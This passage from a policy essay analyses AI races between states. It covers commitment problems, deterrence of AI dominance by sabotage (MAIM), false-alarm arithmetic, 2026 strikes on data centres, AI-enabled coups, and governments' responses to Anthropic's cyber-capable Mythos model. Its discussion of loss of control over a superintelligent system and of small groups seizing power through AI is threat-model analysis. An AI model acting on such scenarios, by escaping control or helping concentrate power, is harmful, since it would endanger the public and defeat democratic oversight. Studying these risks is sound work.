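In the late 1940s the United States was the declining state in this sense, because its monopoly was going to end. It could expect to do much better than 0 afterwards, since it would still have its own bombs to deter an attack. In an AI race, the declining states would be the countries behind the leader. If they believed that the leader would soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they might well expect an outcome close to 0. That fear is also the starting point for MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

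### How a leader could reassure others

The leading state could try to solve the commitment problem itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI made that easy. Patell and Guest see this as a way to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

Penalties for breaking such a promise may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful, even if they look large today. A sincere promise may also fail if the leaders who made it change their minds or leave office.

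Patell and Guest find that giving up something valuable would not be enough for the United States to show good faith. A government that secretly planned to dominate others would be willing to make the same sacrifice, because it would gain even more than a peaceful government from avoiding an early attack. Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival.

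The measures Patell and Guest propose for the near future are modest:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave.
- The Defense Department could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI helped to develop.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

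The wording of such a law would matter. An earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to a strike by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and take an hour.

A more ambitious idea is to place American chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could disable or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Patell and Guest also suggest weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically shut down important American assets after an American first strike. These measures would require major technical advances, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. Its rivals would also need to know that it had no secret weapons or data centres outside the arrangement.

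Reassurance is easier if the rival is uncertain about the future. In the example above, suppose the declining state thinks there is a probability q that the rising state will take everything. Otherwise it expects to keep half the prize in each later period. Over ten periods, fighting is worth 4, and waiting is worth up to

1 + 9 × 0.5 × (1 − q)

Waiting is better for a rival if q is below one third. The United States would therefore only have to make abuse of its power seem unlikely enough that a rival preferred to wait, without having to prove that it would never abuse that power.

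A coup would undo much of this reassurance. New rulers could ignore Congress, replace officials and retrain the models. They would find it harder to recover chips under foreign control, so outsiders should probably value such control more than promises that depend on American institutions.

### The dispute over a democratic lead

Some people think democracies should first secure a lead in AI and then negotiate from that position. Amadori and colleagues trace this argument to 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. If advanced AI can give one side lasting military superiority, supporters of this view would rather it went to countries with elections and courts than to an authoritarian state. A democracy that held back could not be sure that China would do the same.

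Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly winning the AI race, it should offer its rivals a deal. It would share the benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept limits on the technology's spread. Like the Baruch Plan, the deal would require rivals to accept controls while the United States kept its advantage, so they would have to trust a promise they could no longer enforce.

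Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and accept for the sake of argument that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They then describe three dangers that follow from this assumption:

- **War.** Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Strict secrecy might make this more likely, because rivals that could not steal the technology would have fewer ways to keep up.
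- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if its developers could not control it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

On this account, a democracy could win the race and stop being a democracy. This is a strong objection to any plan for a democratic lead that does not explain who would control the winning system.

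Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries would prefer mutual restraint if they could trust one another. In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers a state needs very little trust, and even imperfect inspections might provide enough.

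The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the state would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back. People who want a democratic lead generally expect winning to be worth much more than Katzke and Futerman do, because they think good institutions and technical work can reduce the three dangers.

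Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites, and would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But AI companies sell their most advanced models to the public, so outsiders might mistake such a project for ordinary business expansion. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

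### How AI differs from the bomb

The number of bombs was a reasonable measure of American nuclear power, and it could grow only as fast as large industrial plants produced uranium and plutonium. AI capability has no comparable measure. A developer can copy a finished model onto more chips in hours, and better software can make the same chips more useful. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore slow a country's progress without firmly limiting what its AI could do.

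A nuclear test is also easier to detect than a new AI model. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. A company could train a much better model and use it internally for months without giving foreign governments any such signal.

Catching up in AI may also bring less security than catching up in nuclear weapons did. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. The Soviet Union therefore did not need to match the American stockpile to be reasonably safe. AI has no obvious level at which a further lead stops mattering, so a country that took a year to reach the leader's current level might still be in danger.

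A monopoly in AI is less likely to last, however, because advances spread more easily. Rivals may need months to copy an advance, compared with the four years the Soviet Union took to build a bomb.

If one country pulled ahead in AI, the most important difference from the nuclear monopoly might be how much time there was for talks. The Baruch Plan failed almost 17 months after Hiroshima, but the United States still had only about nine bombs, and the delay had not left the Soviet Union at its mercy. If talks took that long during a rapid advance in AI, the leading country could become strong enough to ignore them before they ended.

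## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond with sabotage to any state's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect governments to try to stop a rival's AI project, although the United States chose not to use force against the Soviet nuclear bomb program in the four years it had to do so.

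### How MAIM would work

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to stop the project whether or not the rival can control the system. The rival may use a system it controls to disarm or coerce everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the rival. The rival could promise to behave well, but the commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe.

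Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and a small lead quickly becomes a very large one.

Governments would respond in steps, beginning with espionage. If they found a project that alarmed them, they would move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and then strikes on data centres. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next. Ideally, no government would go beyond espionage, because all of them would know that a bid for dominance was likely to fail.

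The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, states threaten to act before superintelligence exists, rather than to respond after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

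Several measures would make the arrangement more stable:

- Governments would tell one another which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate.
- They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid fortifying their data centres, because rivals could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would accept inspections, so that rivals did not have to rely on spies alone.

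MAIM is both a prediction about what governments will do and a recommendation about what they should do. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, supposes that the United States leads and China is the one threatening sabotage. The prediction then depends on three premises:

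| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent. The estimates are one person's judgement, but the example shows that a plan can be unlikely to work even if each of its premises is more likely than not.

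### Whether rivals would expect to be dominated

In an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, doubts that AI could give anyone dominance over a nuclear-armed state. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to get thousands of uncertain steps right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse. The target could meanwhile add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon points out that North Korea is quite safe from invasion despite having a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, and he argues that economic growth from AI would not change that.

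If Fearon is right, China and Russia would be risking war to prevent something that could not happen to them. Countries without nuclear weapons would have more to fear, but they are the least able to threaten sabotage.

Karl Mueller of RAND replies in the same collection that leaders' beliefs are what matter. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless, or it might wrongly feel safe. Chinese leaders may be content to let the United States make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case sabotage would work against their plans. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites reports that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence,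 so an American breakthrough could catch them unprepared.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that automation will achieve little. This is a good reason to watch the companies closely, but a much weaker reason to attack them.

### Whether rivals could see a bid for dominance

Satellites can detect a missile launch within moments. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it gives off a lot of heat and is too big to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to follow their work.

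It is much harder to see what the chips inside a data centre are doing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the RAND collection that outside signals alone will probably not reveal whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes. He suggests that countries could instead account for how they use their chips. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so if a country can show that a chip spent time on one task, that time was not available for a secret project. Inspectors would then try to reduce unexplained computing, or "dark compute", to a level that rivals could tolerate.

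Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, are more pessimistic. Civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need very detailed access to tell them apart, and that access could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to fear inspections in 1946.

Even full access might not reveal how capable an AI system will become. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can become much more capable after its initial training. The paper also argues that the plan is circular. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they might not know when to carry out the threat.

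Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into formal verification, because governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason. This might work over several years, but in the meantime governments would be basing their threats on their least reliable information.

### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspected projects, and 5 per cent of them are near dominance. The agencies flag 80 per cent of these and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest.

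There are 50 dangerous projects, of which the agencies flag 40. There are 950 harmless ones, of which they flag 95. The chance that a flagged project is truly near dominance is therefore

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Seven out of ten alarms are false, even though the agencies judge most projects correctly. Harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are real ones.

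Whether a government should act on such an alarm depends on the action it is considering. If the alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a response is worthwhile only if the good it would do by stopping a real bid for dominance is at least about 2.4 times the harm it would do if the alarm were false. A demand for an inspection easily meets this condition. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country probably does not, since a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war.

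Governments could wait for confirmation from other sources. The table assumes that all sources have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Sources that must all flag the project | Chance that a flagged project is truly near dominance | Share of dangerous projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 77% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 51% |

Requiring confirmation from three sources makes alarms reliable, but the agencies then miss almost half the dangerous projects. Real sources are unlikely to be independent. A satellite image, an intercepted message and an informant may all reflect the same boast by a company's chief executive. Seeking confirmation also leaves less time to respond.

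Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether faster progress would make such mistakes more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so rapid progress that rivals can observe might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and leaders may have only weeks to interpret a major change. Kreps assumes that governments could see indicators such as test results and the scale of training. If they could not, faster progress would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

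### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as distinct as a nuclear attack. A country could add a few more chips and automate a little more research each month, and no single month would seem to justify attacking it.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, but this may be hard to recognise in practice. If even senior people at Google DeepMind describe its progress towards self-improving AI differently from one another, a foreign intelligence agency will have trouble deciding whether a company has crossed the line.

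The line may also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. MIRI thinks a recursion could be too fast to identify and stop. It would draw the line much earlier, for instance at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check those more easily, but the world would have to give up or postpone many of AI's benefits. Rivals would also be threatening projects that were still far from dangerous.

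Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

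Vagueness works in these cases partly because both sides know what a cyberattack or an incursion is. With AI, a government might cross a line without realising that its rival had drawn one. Regular talks could reduce this risk. Small, early acts of sabotage could also show that the rival was serious, but only if the government understood who had carried them out and why.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

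MIRI expects sabotage to slow projects rather than stop them. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, teams playing the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep making progress at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample.

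Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that either country could do enough damage with conventional weapons, because each has hundreds of AI-related targets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Blocking supply would be more effective against the United States, which relies on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, than against a country that already makes most of its own chips.

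A delay could be valuable if the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay could have closed the gap. But the United States would be unlikely to accept such a delay while China continued at full speed. Delaney therefore expects China would have to restrain its own projects too.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised another problem in March 2025. A government that gives in to the threat loses its project, and a government that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage also loses its project. It may as well take the chance. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worthwhile when

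100 × (1 − s) > 10

The threat of sabotage therefore deters this government only if s is above 90 per cent. To deter it with less reliable sabotage, rivals would have to threaten additional harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that this would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. The threat would push it towards less risky kinds of research and make it spend money on protection. If it fortified its data centres and rejected talks, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real, but they would come from slowing a bid for dominance, so other countries would still need a plan for using the extra time.

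### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney also objected that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. This changed in 2026, at least between countries already at war. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reports attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

In September, Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres cut off internet access for 100,000 households (TechSpot, *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*, 2026). In early October, Ukrainian drones retaliated by disabling three data centres owned by Yandex, often compared to Google. Yandex's cloud services are part of everyday life in Russia (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). The second Ukrainian strike in two days hit a 63-megawatt site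 in Kaluga and knocked several parts of it offline (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*). On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup so completely that it could not reopen (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

These attacks confirm that cheap drones can disable some data centres, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage could stop a bid for dominance. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) quotes that assessment of the Ukrainian strikes in its headline, but Russia was not a leader in AI before them. The United States has many more sites, some more than ten times the size of the one in Kaluga.

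The attacks also took place during a war, so neither government had to decide whether to start one. Each side had already been striking the other's infrastructure for years. A Chinese attack on an American data centre in peacetime would be a far bigger step. The exchange between Russia and Ukraine suggests that the victim might well respond in kind, and that much of the harm would fall on people who depend on the data centres for ordinary services.

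### Whether the target would retaliate

In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such warnings as proof that vague threats can deter. Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson for MAIM, because if the warnings work, they will deter China from sabotaging American AI. For MAIM to work, the threat of sabotage has to be more frightening than the threat of retaliation.

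Covert sabotage might avoid retaliation, because the victim could not be sure who was responsible. Mueller notes that such attacks are hard to deter but likely to do less damage. An attacker may therefore be unable to do enough damage to matter without risking war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of failure, whatever its source, will discourage a developer. This is reasonable for sabotage meant only to destroy. But the plan also relies on small attacks to warn a rival before larger ones, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may mistake it for an accident or blame the wrong country.

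Delaney argues that the United States might back down because American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and because China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return. But a president who negotiated under attack might look weak, and officials might think China was bluffing.

A US threat to retaliate only against Chinese AI might not deter China. A country losing the race may be happy for both sides to lose their AI projects, since the leader has more to lose. The United States would then have to threaten something worse, and so would China. The leader might also strike first. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars that states might start to secure the benefits of AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

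Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and is ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create this danger even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think Russia, for instance, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

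They are right that governments would be tempted to attack even without the doctrine. Talks about thresholds and escalation could make an attack less likely by preventing misunderstandings. But preparing options for sabotage and leaving data centres exposed would also make it easier for a government to order an attack because of a false alarm. The case for talks and inspections is therefore much stronger than the case for the threat.

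### Giving more states a part in deterrence

As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, MAIM is mainly for great powers that can spy on and sabotage one another. A multi-sovereign version would involve many more countries, which would create an international organisation to move most frontier compute to a few secure, remote sites. The organisation would supervise AI development there and monitor how members used the results. Its early structure would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries, including France and West Germany, under a common authority after the Second World War.

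Both the organisation and its members could stop dangerous work. The organisation could withdraw a country's access to models and chips. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to switch off computing equipment remotely. As a last resort, countries with the means could attack a site themselves. If plotters or a single government captured the organisation, members could still act against it.

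France, Britain and other European countries could start such a coalition before the United States or China joined. They could announce what kinds of AI project they would consider intolerable, without setting an exact threshold, and use the announcement to press the leading countries to cooperate.

The voting rule would greatly affect the risk of false alarms. Suppose ten members each judge a harmless project independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous.

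| Who can stop the project | Chance of stopping a harmless project |
|---|---|
| Any one member | 65% |
| Three members together | 7% |
| Five members together | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, shared decisions are much safer, and even the five-member rule would stop more than 99 per cent of dangerous projects if each member recognised them 80 per cent of the time. But allies that share intelligence would often make the same mistake, so the true benefit would be smaller. The option to attack alone is also a serious weakness, because the most alarmed member could act whatever the others thought.

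The main obstacle is persuading the United States and China to join the organisation. They would have to put most of their best chips under foreign supervision and let a minority of other countries switch the chips off. A shared licensing system for chips faces the same obstacle, though it would demand less of them. A European coalition could influence debates in both countries, but it would be threatening countries that supply most of its AI and, in the case of the United States, much of its defence.

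### Treating the transition as many gradual steps

Mazarr proposes a strategy that doesn't involve threatening sabotage. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, at different times in different fields. A better drug-discovery model would not give its owner better missile defences, and new weapons would still take years to build. There would then be no single moment when a state could achieve dominance or its rivals would have a good reason to attack.

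Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against accidents and misuse. Protection would include dispersing, concealing and fortifying AI infrastructure, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. He aims to recreate the real basis of nuclear stability, which was that neither side could gain from striking first.

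*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND paper, develops the idea of resilience further. It recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The strategy includes ways to counter new military capabilities that AI gives to adversaries.

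These strategies avoid the problem of attacking on poor evidence, and most of the preparations would be useful even if progress were fast. But a country that hides and disperses its data centres makes it harder for rivals to know what it is doing, which could increase the fear that the promises are meant to reduce. Countries that cannot keep up in AI would also get little from a plan that relies on staying close to the leader.

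The biggest risk is that Mazarr is wrong about the pace of AI progress. If automated research suddenly made a small lead much larger, a promise not to interfere would protect the leader just when its rivals had most reason to stop it. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion. Governments could prepare by agreeing which observations would show that progress was no longer gradual and should trigger urgent talks and inspections.

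### Whether MAIM could stop a coup

MAIM is poorly suited to a domestic coup. Like a chip embargo, it targets the development of new AI, which the plotters may not need. Running existing models usually takes much less compute than developing new ones, and the plotters could reserve whatever compute survived an attack for the police and the armed forces, so hospitals and banks would probably lose service first.

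The country may also be an ally. Hendrycks and Khoja say even allies would be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion, because they would suffer if the developer lost control. But Britain and Japan rely on American forces and would be very unlikely to sabotage an American project, even under an illegitimate president. The countries most willing to act would be rivals such as Russia and China, whose motives few Americans would trust.

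An attack could easily help the plotters. It would give undecided officials and soldiers a patriotic reason to obey whoever was in charge. It would also give the new rulers an excuse for emergency powers, and they could accuse the opposition of working with the enemy. In Niger, sanctions and a closed border alone angered many people.

Even the threat of sabotage could make a coup more likely. A government that feared attacks on its AI projects might put the projects under the control of a few trusted officials, restrict what the legislature could learn about them and give the security services more authority. Those changes would help a small group seize power.

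The threat of sabotage might be more relevant after a coup, if the new rulers used the state's AI to pursue dominance abroad. Other countries would then face the external danger that Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM to deter. But the new rulers might have consolidated power at home by then, in which case sabotage could at most limit what they did to other countries.

If the lawful leader asked for help, friendly governments could suspend the AI services that the usurper was running in data centres on their territory. This would be better than sabotage because they could easily reverse it once the crisis was over, and the restored government would still have working data centres.

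## Claude Mythos in 2026: how governments responded to a capability held by one company

Sabotage, sanctions and suspended services all depend on outsiders learning in time that someone has gained unusual power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company kept it off the market and chose who could use it. This was not a coup, because Anthropic took no public office, threatened nobody, and complied when the US government ordered it to withdraw two later models. But for a time one company had a capability that most governments lacked, and the dates on which governments reacted are public.

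### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes thousands of serious flaws that Mythos had found within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software's developers had not known about them, so no fixes existed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

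The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own checks on Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take people about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos got stuck in a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. By mid-May, a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

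The testers gave Mythos access to the networks and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore do not show that the model could break into a ministry's well-defended network.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for letting defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. The 11 outside launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software received access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the Financial Times named 14 countries friendly to the United States, including France, India, Japan and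 South Korea.

### How quickly governments reacted

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; US officials warn bank chiefs | 0 |
| 17 April | Canada's finance minister and central bank governor discuss it publicly | 10 |
| 15 May | British authorities tell financial firms how to prepare | 38 |
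| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to more than 15 countries | 56 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from two newer models | 66 |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies issue a joint warning | 76 |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the ban | 84 |
| 31 August | G20 finance ministers meet, with a letter on AI and cyber risk before them | 146 |

The first official meeting took place on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They had a head start because Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials. It also helped that the bankers were in town for other meetings that day, according to White House adviser Kevin Hassett, quoted in Claims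 Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Canada moved almost as fast. A Bank of Canada group that includes the finance ministry and the major banks discussed Mythos in the week of the announcement (CFJC Today, *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*, 2026). By 17 April, the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was calling it a "test case" for how governments react to new technology (Lord, 2026). Canada's bank regulator also warned banks' technology chiefs in an April email, which became public only in July under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, 2026). Governments can therefore act sooner than their public statements suggest.

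The Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after warning banks about it, while JPMorganChase, which it supervises, had access from the start, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey (National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies, including China, which was not among the countries named in the Glasswing expansion.

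The public guidance was mostly advice. On 15 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*, the three bodies told firms to find and fix flaws faster and to prepare for disruption, but said they were adding no new requirements. At the end of August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He asked authorities to support the safe release of new models, according to the FSB (2026).

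Governments that learn of a danger can evidently warn the most exposed companies within hours or days. In this case they used existing channels, since central bankers know whom to call at each large bank. Responding to an AI-enabled coup would require similar contacts with parliaments, electoral commissions and military commanders abroad.

### The Five Eyes statement

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. On 22 June six officials from their cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and shortening the time between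 the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

In the statement, the agencies told leaders of organisations, especially boards and executives, to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

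The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies named no company or model and reported no particular attack under way. They also did not say who should have access to such models or what the five governments would do together in an emergency. Over the next two days, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre repeated the call at home in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security did the same in a statement (2026).

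Five close allies thus took 76 days to publish shared advice. This suggests how long even friendly governments may take to issue an agreed public message when they have no deadline. It is a poor measure of how fast they could act in a crisis, because they had probably been exchanging information privately since April.

### The American order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse. It offered Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, only to invited organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both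 models off for everyone.

Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this decision had not followed a transparent process set out in law.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026), but Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Users abroad regained access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

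This was the fastest binding measure of the episode, and one government took it alone. When the Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning, that government, itself a Five Eyes member, was still barring citizens of the other four countries from the newest models. Earlier models, including Mythos Preview, stayed available, which limited the practical damage. But a president carrying out a self-coup could use the same kind of order to cut foreign governments off from defensive tools in an evening.

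The blanket shutdown also shows a difficulty with relying on an AI company to cut off a usurper. The company can do this selectively only if it already knows which accounts belong to the usurper's ministries and which belong to hospitals or the lawful opposition.

### Why outsiders learn late

AI companies can use a model themselves long before they tell anyone else about it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company reviewed it internally for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. That use began on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Outside testers, including government organisations, examined the model before its release, but most governments had no arrangement to test it.

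Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general sale. The policy does require the company to update its risk discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. That requirement does not apply if the company keeps the model to itself. For models used only internally, whether an update is required depends largely on whether the company judges them to pose significant extra risks.

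Disclosure law as of late 2026 has similar gaps:

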